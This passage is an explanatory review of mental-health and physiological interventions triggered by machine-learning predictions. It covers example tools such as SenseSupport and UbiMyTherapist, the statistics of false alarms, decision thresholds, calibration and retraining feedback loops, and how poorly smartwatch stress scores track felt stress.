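# Safety and Reliability of Health Interventions That Act on Machine-Learning Predictions of Mental and Physiological States

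## How a predicted state becomes an intervention

Some health apps and devices use a model to estimate a person's current or near-future mental or physical condition, called the predicted state. A decision rule then determines what action to take, if any. For example, a smartwatch app detects signs of stress and offers a breathing exercise. A monitoring service predicts that a patient with bipolar disorder is heading for a new episode and alerts the clinic. An insulin pump reduces its dose because its software predicts that blood glucose will fall.

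The data come from people's own reports or from sensors. In ecological momentary assessment, people answer short surveys several times a day during their daily lives. In digital phenotyping, software infers behaviour or mental state from data such as movement, location or heart rate, which phones and wearables collect without any effort from the user. The appeal of these methods is that help can arrive when a person needs it. A therapist who sees a patient on Tuesdays cannot be there for a craving on Friday night, but a phone usually is. If the tool estimates the person's state poorly, however, its help may be timed no better than at random.

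### From sensor to action

SenseSupport, a tool for people with bulimia nervosa or binge eating disorder, is a convenient example because each of its steps is easy to see. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* (Van Genugten, Thong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works and how it performed in a trial with 30 patients, all of whom also had weekly therapy.

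The chain starts with a wearable monitor that reads the patient's glucose every five minutes. Sensors slip, run out of battery and come off, and in the trial the researchers obtained only 67.4% of expected readings. Such gaps are more serious than the percentage suggests if people remove the sensor at particular times, such as during a bad week, because the readings that matter are then missing.

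Next, software estimates the state by inferring from the rise and fall of glucose whether the patient has eaten, binged, purged or fasted. Most bodily signals have more than one cause; a fast pulse, for example, can result from fear or from climbing stairs. The model's estimates also reflect any faults in its ground truth, the measurements its developers treated as correct during training. For emotions, the ground truth is usually the person's own rating on a questionnaire. Users may also differ from the people in the training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

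A decision rule then determines how the system responds to the prediction. For example, SenseSupport sends a message if the software detects fasting. Even when the estimate is right, a rule can go wrong because its threshold is so low that the phone buzzes all day, or because it doesn't account for whether the person is driving.

The action is a reminder to eat regularly. The patient may not see it, may ignore it, or may find it annoying. It could also do harm. *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* (2026) warns that a prompt at an unfavourable moment might trigger the processes that sustain the disorder, and argues that researchers need to understand those processes before they build the tool.

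The last step is to record what happened, and these records can be hard to interpret. Binge eating fell steeply over SenseSupport's twelve-week trial. But the researchers had switched the messages on and off in two-week blocks, and of the weekly measures of dietary restraint, only the desire for an empty stomach was significantly lower in the "on" weeks, by a small margin. Without the "off" weeks, the effect of the therapy could easily have been attributed to the tool. Logs can also make a successful prompt look like a false alarm, because in both cases an alarm is followed by no binge.

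### The parts of a just-in-time adaptive intervention

SenseSupport is a just-in-time adaptive intervention, a digital intervention in which the person's estimated state and context determine, from moment to moment, whether to offer support and which kind. The standard vocabulary comes from *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* (Nahum-Shani et al., 2016), which was written because technical capacity had advanced well ahead of theory and evidence about how to use it. The paper divides such an intervention into six parts. The right-hand column below describes each part for a small smartphone tool against depressive rumination, the habit of repeatedly going over the same dark thoughts.

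| Part | Meaning | In the rumination tool |
|---|---|---|
| Distant (distal) outcome | The long-term goal, usually clinical | Less depressive rumination |
| Near (proximal) outcome | A short-term change that should lead to the long-term goal | Breaking off a spell of rumination |
| Intervention options | The kinds of support on offer | Messages and exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy |
| Tailoring variables | Information that determines when and how to intervene | A stressful event in the past three hours, whether it set off rumination, the kind of trigger, and whether the person is busy |
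| Decision points | The times at which support may go out | After each of five daily surveys |
| Decision rules | The link between all of these | If an event set off rumination and the person is free, send an exercise that fits the trigger; otherwise send nothing |

Two of the tailoring variables are vulnerability and receptivity. Vulnerability is a period in which a person is prone to a bad outcome or a harmful behaviour. Receptivity is the person's ability and willingness to take in support and use it. (Nahum-Shani and colleagues also describe states of opportunity, when a person is open to a change for the better.) A person can be vulnerable without being receptive. Someone in the middle of a panic, for example, may need help more than at any other time of day but be least able to read a paragraph about breathing. A tool that times its support well therefore needs to estimate both, and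 either estimate can be wrong.

### Who acts, and whether the rule changes

The consequences of an error depend a good deal on who, if anyone, decides whether to act on the estimate. In relapse warning, software looks days or weeks ahead and alerts a clinician, who can phone the patient to check and decide that nothing is wrong. A false alarm takes up staff time and may unsettle the patient. In momentary prompting, the message goes straight to the user, who can dismiss it. In a closed-loop system, software uses measurements to adjust an insulin dose or the strength of brain stimulation without a person deciding each time, so an error affects the body directly.

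Many models predict a state without triggering an intervention. *Harnessing digital health interventions to address the heterogeneity of depression* (2025) lists a group of sensing studies that only produce forecasts. In one study of 65 people, a model combined phone-sensor data with surveys to predict scores on a two-question depression scale. Its average error was 0.80 points for the same evening, about 25% better than a simple baseline, and 1.35 points for the next day, only about 12% better. A tool meant to intervene before a bad day would have to rely on the less accurate next-day forecast.

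Decision rules also differ in whether they change over time. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Weight Management Among Adults With Excess Body Weight* (2025) describes examples of both kinds. B-MOBILE uses fixed rules. After 30 to 120 minutes of sitting, the phone suggests a walk of 3, 6 or 12 minutes. DietAlert warns dieters of a coming lapse. Its developers trained the initial model on two weeks of data from a group, and the model then adapts to each user in real time. Other algorithms learn which action to take by trying options and favouring those that seem to work. Because these algorithms have little data at first, *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (2025) recommends fixed or random timing for new users.

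Fixed rules are cruder, but they have a large safety advantage because people get the same version that researchers tested. A tool that learns during use keeps changing after its trial ends.

### What mental-health tools have used in practice

Van Genugten and colleagues examined how much just-in-time interventions for mental health use sensors and machine learning, which descriptions of such interventions tend to emphasize. They searched nine databases in August 2023, screened 1,419 records, and included nine papers on five tools: two for bulimia, and one each for depressive rumination, insomnia and stress in pregnancy. They counted only tools whose developers used the term "just-in-time adaptive intervention", so the review excluded similar systems with other names.

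Four of the five tools relied at least partly on surveys. Only SenseSupport and the pregnancy tool, which included a wireless heart monitor, collected any data passively. The review states that all five used machine learning for their decision rules, but it counts decision trees as machine learning, and four of the tools used a tree of if-then questions. SenseSupport was the only one to combine passive sensing with a more complex algorithm. Only the rumination tool took receptivity into account, and none of the five changed its decision rules over time. The choice of decision points mostly depended on how many surveys people will tolerate in a day, which gives little indication of when help is useful.

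The rumination tool did much better than no treatment in a trial with 18 people. CBT+, one of the bulimia tools, was tested against a more demanding comparison. All 55 participants had weekly therapy and recorded their eating in the app, and 29 of them also received the timed messages. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them in symptoms or in the use of therapy skills. The trial gives no sign of a large benefit from the messages, though it was small enough to have missed a modest one.

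Several systems since then have moved closer to the designs promised in older descriptions. *Real-Time Stress Monitoring, Detection, and Management in College Students* (2025) describes mHELP, in which a machine-learning model on a smartwatch detects stressful moments, asks the student to respond, and offers short breathing or focus exercises. *Participatory development and proof-of-concept of a dyadic-based, AI-driven, just-in-time adaptive intervention mechanism* (2025), a trial protocol for preventing anxiety and depression, uses both surveys and passive sensing. Language models now also write the messages that users receive. *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026) describes EmBot, a chatbot that starts a conversation when a wearable detects stress. Several of the experts who tried it wanted the chatbot to state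 the reason for the detection, such as a raised heart rate. That seems right, because a user who has just run for a bus can then discount the alarm. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) has since tested a wearable-informed chatbot in a longitudinal field study.

Some interventions still rely on surveys. In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* (Elmer, Wolf and colleagues, 2025), survey answers triggered a suggestion to contact friends or family. Over 18 days, 25 people waiting for psychotherapy completed 2,689 surveys and received 377 interventions, about one for every seven surveys. That is a lot of surveys to fill in for each intervention, which explains why developers want to use sensors instead.

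### How to score a yes-or-no prediction

Whether sensors can detect a person's state well enough to guide an intervention depends on their accuracy, which can mean several things. A model's yes-or-no prediction about that state has four possible outcomes.

| | State present | State absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Model reports the state** | Correct alarm (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
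| **Model does not report it** | Missed case (false negative) | Correct silence (true negative) |

The usual measures all come from these four cells:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model catches.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, and it drops as the state gets rarer even if sensitivity and specificity hold steady.
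- Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.
- The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Plain accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is the figure most likely to appear in a headline and the easiest to misread. If a person is calm 90% of the time, a model that always predicts calm is 90% accurate but useless for detecting stress. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on calm and stressed periods, is 50%.

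### UbiMyTherapist, as designed and as tested

Press coverage has described UbiMyTherapist, a 2026 prototype from the University of Ottawa, as an assistant that detects distress and offers help unasked. Karim Al Ghoul developed it for a doctorate and published it with Raina Sharma, Hussein Al Osman and Abdulmotaleb El Saddik in an IEEE paper, *UbiMyTherapist: A Digital Twin MultiModal LLM-based System with Emotion Detection*. In *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, Al Ghoul (2026) describes the whole design and is open about how much of it exists.

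The design covers every step from measurement to intervention. A watch, phone and earbuds collect pulse, other body signals and speech, and the user can also type. Separate models estimate emotion from body signals, voice and text, and a further step weighs these estimates against one another. In "reactive" mode, the software responds only when the user writes or speaks. In "proactive" mode, it contacts the user when the models estimate that the user is in a negative state, and may offer a short spoken breathing exercise in the car or a guided meditation at home. A language model writes the reply using psychology texts, the user's medical history and a stored record of recent emotions. Each new estimate is added to that record, so a wrong one can affect later conversations as well as the current one.

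For the estimating step, Al Ghoul trained models on the wrist pulse signal alone. The data came from 28 volunteers who read a book, did timed arithmetic and relaxed on a virtual beach. Their questionnaire ratings served as ground truth. Al Ghoul compared twelve model designs, testing each on people who were not in the training data. The best AUC was 0.68 for arousal, 0.69 for valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and 0.70 for relaxation. These scores are better than chance, but the models would still make many errors in daily use.

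Accuracy was also misleading for valence. The design with the highest accuracy, 70%, had an AUC of only 0.59, because it did well on pleasant states and badly on unpleasant ones. On the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and runs from 0 to 1, the best result for any design was 0.80 on high valence and 0.50 on low valence, which is presumably the state a proactive mode would most need to detect.

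In the user study, 24 participants each played a fictional person (a student before exams, a man grieving for a friend, or a woman with borderline personality disorder) and typed to four chatbots: plain GPT-4o, GPT-4o with instructions to act as a therapist, a version that also drew on a therapy textbook, and the full prototype. For the full prototype, Al Ghoul supplied simulated emotion records to match each script, instead of data from a watch worn by the participant. None of the chatbots spoke aloud or contacted participants first.

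Participants rated how much each conversation resembled therapy on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were 1.25, 3.38, 3.92 and 4.50, in that order, so about two thirds of the total gain came from the written instructions. Five mental-health professionals who read a sample of transcripts also rated the full prototype highest, at 4.02, compared with 3.82 for the version with instructions only. Only the last increase in the participants' ratings, from 3.92 to 4.50, might reflect emotional data, but the full prototype also added the character's medical and personal history, and the study cannot separate the two. The order of use may also have helped the full prototype, because 16 of the 24 participants used it last, none used it first, and they gave their ratings only after using all four versions.

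Public accounts of the system mostly omitted this. Popa (2026), in *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds*, presented it as detecting distress and offering support before the user asks. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI* quotes Al Ghoul as saying the results confirmed that "integrating real-time emotional context makes a real difference", although the emotional context in the study was artificial and was not supplied in real time. The same announcement lists live interventions triggered by smartwatch signals among the team's plans. No participant received an unprompted message, so nobody yet knows how often UbiMyTherapist would message someone who was fine or fail to message someone in distress.

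## What probability theory says about acting on uncertain predictions

A detector's positive predictive value falls as the state it detects gets rarer, often so far that most alarms are false. It depends on the detector's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate, which is the share of days, people or moments with the state present.

### Most alarms about a rare state are false

Suppose a detector checks 100 people for a state such as severe distress once a day for 100 days, giving 10,000 person-days. Suppose also that the state is present on 1% of them, or 100. With a sensitivity of 80%, the detector catches 80 of these and misses 20. With a specificity of 95%, it raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 13.9%, are correct.

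Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, puts this calculation in general form:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The low figure is easier to understand in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that the state is present by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. That is fairly strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 99, so an alarm raises them only to 16 to 99.

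Over 90 days, one person would get about 4.5 false alarms and, on average, less than one correct alarm. Many people could probably tolerate that. But if the detector checked ten times a day with the same error rates, there would be about 45 false alarms. The next table shows the same detector at different base rates.

| Days with the state present | Correct alarms per 10,000 days | False alarms per 10,000 days | Share of alarms that are correct | Share of silent days with the state present |
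|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87.3% | 8.3% |

When a state is rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. At a base rate of 1%, a detector with 95% specificity would be right in only 16.8% of its alarms even if it caught every case. With 99% specificity and 80% sensitivity, 44.7% of its alarms would be correct.

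Accuracy alone hides all this in real data too. Epstein, Tyburski and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of stress and drug craving ninety minutes in the future*, trained models on location data from 189 outpatients in treatment for opioid addiction. Before a model had any data from the patient being assessed, its accuracy for heroin craving was 80% and its sensitivity was zero. Accuracy was that high only because craving was absent about 81% of the time. After 16 weeks of tailoring to each patient, accuracy reached 93%, but sensitivity was still only 47%. Positive predictive value usually peaked in the high 70s, and it was lower for patients who had fewer cravings, as Bayes' rule implies.

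### When an alarm is worth acting on

Whether 13.9% is too low depends on the action. Let B be the gain from acting when the state is present, and C the cost of acting when it is absent, each compared with doing nothing. If the probability of the state is p, the expected gain from acting is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Acting is better when the gain is larger, which is the case when

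p > C / (B + C)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits this rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote it in the equivalent form 1 / (1 + B/C).

If a needed breathing prompt does 20 times as much good as an unneeded one does harm (B = 20, C = 1), the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. An alarm that is right 13.9% of the time is therefore well worth acting on. Over the 10,000 days, the 80 needed prompts do 1,600 units of good and the 495 unneeded ones do 495 units of harm, for a net gain of 1,105. If the ratio is only 4 to 1, as for a more intrusive step such as phoning a relative, the threshold rises to 20%, and acting on every alarm from the same detector produces a net loss of 175 units.

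Doctors use this reasoning too, often without the arithmetic. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. That choice implies he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

A tool should also do more good than giving everyone the help all the time. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that each comparison depends on one observed rate. Acting on alarms is better than never acting when the share of alarms that are correct is above the threshold, and better than always acting when the share of cases without an alarm in which the state is present is below it. In the last row of the table above, the state is present on 8.3% of days without an alarm, which is more than the 4.8% threshold for the breathing prompt. If 30% of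 days are bad and a needless prompt does as little harm as that threshold implies, a reminder every evening would do more good than the detector.

For serious outcomes, the threshold can be very low. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) cites an economic evaluation of suicide prediction in US primary care, which found that safety planning with follow-up phone calls would be cost-effective if as few as 0.8% of flagged patients went on to attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the figure was 1.7%. Anyone who criticises or defends a suicide model on the basis of its positive predictive value therefore needs to specify the action it would trigger, since a rate that justifies a phone call may be far too low to justify a forced hospital admission.

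The rule changes when the tool forecasts an event that the help is supposed to prevent, such as a relapse, because nobody has the "state" yet and the help will fail for some people who need it. For these cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a threshold equal to the harm of the treatment, relative to the harm of the event, divided by the proportion by which the treatment cuts the risk. Less effective help therefore requires a higher predicted risk. Suppose the burden of extra clinic visits is 2% as bad as a relapse. If the visits prevent 20% of relapses, they are worthwhile for anyone whose risk without them is above 10%. If they prevent only 5%, the threshold is 40%.

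### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

These rules compare a predicted probability with a threshold, so they work only if the model is calibrated, meaning that among people to whom it gives a risk of 20%, about 20% have the event. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks people. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heart-attack model whose probabilities are all 20 times too low. The error wouldn't change its AUC, but a patient with a 40% risk would hear that it was 2% and might go without preventive treatment.

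Hoessly notes that if a model overestimates risk, low-risk people end up in the flagged group, and acting on the alarms can become worse than doing nothing. If it underestimates risk, more people who need help end up in the unflagged group, and using the model can become worse than helping everyone. A tool with a single threshold doesn't need perfect calibration, only a true rate that is above the threshold in the flagged group and below it in the unflagged group.

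Even that can fail when a tool moves to a new population. Suppose developers test the detector from the earlier example in a clinic where patients are in distress on 10% of days. An alarm there means a 64% chance of distress, which is enough to justify phoning a relative. Then they release the app to the public, where the base rate is 1%. Even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the app would still display 64% when the correct figure was 13.9%, and relatives would get many needless calls.

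Despite this, the reviews cited in *Calibration* (2019) found that researchers report calibration much less often than discrimination (how well a model separates cases from non-cases). Seyedsalehi and Fazel say that the literature on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked calibration. They also argue that models should report probabilities instead of sorting people into "high risk" and "low risk". A calibrated probability would help with the phone call to a relative, because the 13.9% is an average over strong and weak alarms, and some of the strong ones may be above 20%. The tool could then reserve the call for those alarms and send a breathing prompt for the rest.

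The usual remedy for poor calibration is to adjust the model's output until it matches the new data. Swaminathan and colleagues object to doing this without first finding the cause. In one of their examples, a model overestimated delirium in intensive care, possibly because some hospitals sedated patients differently. If a hospital is about to change its sedation practice, a model adjusted to the old practice will soon be wrong again. There is even more reason to investigate first when the tool itself causes the poor calibration, which can happen when people act on its predictions.

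### High risk is not the same as high benefit

The relapse threshold of Djulbegovic and colleagues assumes that help cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. If that were true, the people at highest risk would always gain the most, and a service with limited staff could help them first. But suppose that help lowers person A's risk of relapse from 30% to 29%, and person B's from 10% to 5%. A perfectly calibrated model would rank A first, even though helping 100 people like A prevents one relapse and helping 100 people like B prevents five.

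This happens when a person's risk comes from something the intervention doesn't affect. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility* (2025), a modelling study in Chinese populations, compared two groups aged 40 to 60. The group with a lower risk of heart disease but a larger expected benefit from statins had an average LDL cholesterol of 4.0 mmol/L. The group with a higher risk but a smaller expected benefit had an average LDL of 2.4 mmol/L and much higher blood pressure. In mental health, a reminder to take medication might greatly help a patient who forgets it but do nothing for a sicker patient who already takes it reliably. High-risk patients can also benefit less because they are less receptive to an intervention.

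Choosing patients by predicted benefit instead of by blood pressure can make a large difference. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of a trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. Treating people with a systolic pressure of at least 130 mmHg reduced their cardiovascular risk by an estimated 1.65 percentage points on average, while treating those whom a machine-learning model expected to benefit reduced it by 9.36 points. A new trial that chose patients by predicted benefit would be better evidence than this reanalysis of a single trial.

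Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk. A model can learn to predict relapse from records of who relapsed. The benefit of help is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody observes both for the same person. Researchers have to compare similar people who did and didn't get help, preferably in a randomized trial. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) finds that targeting by risk usually beats choosing people at random, so it is a sensible fallback. Targeting by benefit did better, even when the study gave extra weight to helping high-risk people, but part of the evidence comes from simulated estimates of benefit that are more accurate than current methods produce.

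Designers of just-in-time interventions have begun to separate the two questions. *Learning to Intervene* (Aboze and Owobowale, 2026) describes a framework, so far only a proposal, that distinguishes predictive models from causal ones and matches them to decisions such as whom to help, when, and whether to intervene.

### Predictions that erase themselves

Suppose a clinic's model estimates that each of 100 patients has a 60% risk of relapse, and 60 of them would indeed relapse without help. The clinic helps all 100 and prevents half of the relapses, so its records show 30. Anyone who checks the model against those records will conclude that its estimate was twice the true risk. If the developers then retrain the model on the records, it will learn that the same warning signs mean a risk of only 30%. And if the clinic helps only patients whose estimated risk is above 40%, it will stop helping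 patients like these, and 60 in every 100 will relapse. Retraining on the new records will bring the estimate back to 60%, and the cycle can repeat.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares this to concluding that vaccination is no longer necessary because flu has become rare among the vaccinated. The paper proves that when higher predictions lead to more help, there is exactly one point at which retraining stops changing the predictions. Depending on how strongly people react to the predictions, successive models may settle there or end up alternating between two values. The paper considers neither result desirable. Even a model that has settled is misleading, because it predicts the risk that remains after people have acted on its predictions.

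*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a simple way to calculate where retraining leads. In its basic model, the average outcome is a stable part, which doesn't depend on the prediction, plus the prediction multiplied by a feedback coefficient. A positive coefficient makes predictions self-fulfilling and a negative one makes them self-negating. Suppose patients' risk without help is 60%, and each percentage point of predicted risk brings enough help to lower the real risk by 0.6 points. A prediction of 60% then leads to an observed rate of 24%. A retrained model predicts 24%, so patients get less help and the rate rises to 45.6%. With repeated retraining, the predictions settle at 60 / 1.6, or 37.5%.

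If the coefficient is the same for everyone, all predictions shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of patients stays the same but any fixed threshold will be wrong. Hardt's equations also allow the coefficient to vary between patients, which can change the ranking. For example, one patient might have a 60% risk without help and respond well to help (a coefficient of −0.9), while another has a 40% risk and barely responds (−0.1). The retrained model ends up predicting 31.6% for the first patient and 36.4% for the second, so it ranks the first patient lower even though that patient has the higher risk without help and benefits more from it.

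In this model, plain retraining settles only if the coefficient is between −1 and 1. Penalising large predictions during training can make retraining settle under stronger feedback, but it also changes the probabilities. Hardt also shows that if the feedback stays constant, two rounds of retraining are enough to work out its strength and recover the stable part. Real clinics change their staff, treatments and habits, so the feedback may not stay constant for long.

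A more direct remedy, which Liley and colleagues discuss, is to keep a hold-out group for whom the model's score isn't used. The group's outcomes show what happens without the tool, but some people go without help that may work. Recording who received help is easier and worth doing anyway, but it doesn't solve the problem, because staff tend to help the patients they are most worried about.

The feedback is strongest when there is plenty of time to act before the predicted outcome. A watch that detects stress and immediately asks the user to confirm it, before offering any help, mostly avoids the problem, but a model that forecasts a relapse three weeks ahead does not. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) points out that effective help can make a model's predictions inaccurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic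 models*, warn that clinicians may then lose trust in a useful model and abandon it. They suggest measuring how often staff follow the model's recommendations. If staff usually follow them, a drop in accuracy may mean that the tool is working.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

The converse case is worse, because the model stays accurate or even becomes more accurate while patients are harmed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to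 radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it helped. They die sooner than before, and the model separates the two groups even better than it did.

The proof covers a deliberately simple case with two groups of patients, one treatment and a yes-or-no outcome. Before the model is introduced, either everyone gets the treatment or nobody does. Afterwards, only one group gets it, and the mix of patients stays the same. The model does harm if it takes a helpful treatment away from a group or gives a group a treatment that makes it worse. If the treatment helps every group and goes only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall, and it may rise simply because the patients who lost the treatment are doing worse. In numerical experiments, the researchers found harmful cases like this without assuming extreme treatment effects.

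Most prompting tools send prompts to people at high risk, where previously nobody received them. For these tools, a rising AUC is a bad sign. Suppose that, without the tool, 60 of 100 flagged people and 10 of 100 unflagged people would relapse. The AUC is 0.77. If the prompts halve relapses in the flagged group, the AUC falls to 0.66. If they instead increase relapses in that group to 70, the AUC rises to 0.81. A company that monitored only the AUC would therefore keep the harmful prompts instead of the helpful ones.

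Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction stronger. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model gives one group of transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get ECMO and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model puts the group's chance at zero. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will never learn this from its own data.

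Calibration offers no protection either. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction must be useless for treatment decisions, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where the change made no difference to outcomes. This is consistent with the earlier argument that probabilities must be calibrated. The decision to help depends on what would happen without help, and once people have received help, their outcomes no longer show that. A tool needs to estimate the outcome under each available action, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. Both papers favour testing whether using a model does any good through trials that randomly assign some clinicians or hospitals to use it, though Balcarcel and colleagues admit that such trials can take years and cost a lot.

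### The numbers that have to come from elsewhere

The values of B and C in the examples above are invented. Probability theory can't tell us the value of a timely breathing exercise, and Hoessly warns that the calculation becomes arbitrary when the threshold isn't based on the real harms and benefits of the action. Economic studies also rely on assumed values. *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness* (2022) had to assume that clinicians without the tool would judge half of their patients to be at higher risk, and that more intensive care would cut the risk of suicide by 10%. As of 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had measured how using any suicide prediction model affected patients.

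The harm from an error probably also changes with use. The thirtieth false alarm may be more harmful than the first, because by then the user has started to ignore the app, which makes correct alarms less useful too. The absence of an alarm can also do harm if people take it as reassurance. The simple threshold formula counts a missed case as a lost opportunity to help, but someone who would have called a friend and didn't because the app gave no alarm is worse off than with no app.

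Base rates are also uncertain, and small errors in them can reverse a decision. With the detector from the first example, phoning a relative is a mistake if the state is present on 1% of days, but worthwhile if it is present on 2%, because 24.6% of alarms are then correct. The decision changes at a base rate of about 1.5%. Few developers could estimate that precisely how often their future users will be in severe distress, and the rate will differ between users. In the craving study, many patients never reported the craving that the model was meant to predict.

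Even without exact values, the theory shows which judgement somebody has to make. At a base rate of 1%, there are about 6.2 false alarms for every correct one, so somebody has to judge whether the benefit of one timely breathing prompt outweighs the burden of 6.2 needless ones. Users may be able to judge this for themselves, but researchers can't yet do it for them. Epstein and colleagues wrote that "we do not know what qualifies as sufficiently accurate" for a just-in-time app, and that they couldn't say how many false alarms would make a patient stop using one. They suggested letting patients adjust how often the app contacts them, which in effect lets each patient choose the threshold.

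## Whether sensors and models identify mental states in daily life

The calculations in the previous section took a detector's sensitivity and specificity as given. Both depend on how closely the sensor's signal follows the state and on whether the model still works for people and situations absent from its training data. Watches track sleep moderately well but barely track how stressed the wearer feels. Models for depression and anxiety tend to lose much of their accuracy on new data, and some lose all of it.

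### Felt stress and the watch's stress score

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared data from a Garmin watch with its wearers' own reports. Students in the Netherlands wore the watch and answered four short surveys a day for 85 days. The analyses included 781 students for tiredness, 730 for stress and 709 for sleep.

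The watch computes a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, using heart rate, heart rate variability (how much the time between beats varies) and movement. The researchers averaged the scores from the half hour around each survey and compared them with the student's rating, from 1 to 7, of the statement "I feel stressed right now". They compared Garmin's "body battery" energy score with tiredness ratings in the same way, and the night's sleep duration with how well the student reported sleeping. In the table, a standardised association of 1 would mean that the two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

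| State | Measure from the watch | Standardised association | Change in the watch's measure per extra point of self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep quality | Hours asleep | 0.26 | About 20 minutes more |
| Tiredness | Body battery (0–100) | −0.082 | 1.55 points lower |
| Stress | Stress score (0–100) | 0.026 | 0.49 points higher |

If a student went from "not at all" stressed to "very much", the watch's score would rise by an average of about 3 points on its 100-point scale. The score was more than 22 points higher at the evening survey than at the morning one. When time of day was left out of the analysis, self-reported stress explained about 0.1% of the variation in the watch's score.

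Students also differed widely around this average. If individual associations follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, the score fell for roughly a third of students when they felt more stressed.

Siepe and colleagues tried fifteen ways of matching the watch data to the surveys, using windows from 15 minutes to four hours before, around or after each survey, and the result for stress was weak in all of them. Sleep and tiredness had stronger results, even though each was also measured with a single survey question, which is crude. A more serious limitation is that the students were mostly calm, with an average stress rating of 2.4 out of 7, and the study had excluded people with moderate or severe depression. Results might be stronger in people whose stress varies more.

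### Why the heart is a poor guide to distress

Heart signals track arousal, which is how activated the body is. Fear and excitement both speed up the heart and make its beats more regular. They differ in how pleasant they feel, but the pulse carries little information about that. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, says a raised heart rate could mean that someone is stressed or sexually aroused. A raised reading may also have a cause other than emotion. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which the same Garmin model showed raised stress after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects.

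A better algorithm can't do much about this if its only input is the pulse. Garmin's algorithm may add other problems, but it is proprietary, so outsiders can't check. About 57% of stress scores in the student study were between 0 and 25, the range Garmin labels as rest, with a cluster at exactly 25. The researchers speculate that Garmin wants to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed.

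When a watch's stress reading disagrees with how its wearer feels, the watch may still be right, because felt stress and bodily stress are different things. Researchers call this difference the semantic gap. Even in laboratory experiments that put people under stress, feelings and bodily responses sometimes barely agree. Siepe and colleagues take this explanation seriously and point out that a sensor could still help predict later illness precisely because it captures something people don't report.

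A laboratory study supports part of the reply. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025), 60 people rested and did mentally stressful tasks while wearing a Garmin watch and a chest strap. The watch's stress score differed between rest and task and correlated with the strap's heart measurements, but it had only marginal value for predicting how stressed people felt. Plain heart rate did better than the score that Garmin derives from it.

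The watch does measure arousal, but whether that is good enough depends on what the tool is for. A tool meant to reduce strain on the heart could reasonably act on arousal. A tool that offers breathing exercises to people who feel overwhelmed has to detect when they feel that way, so the semantic gap counts as error.

### Asking people after each alarm

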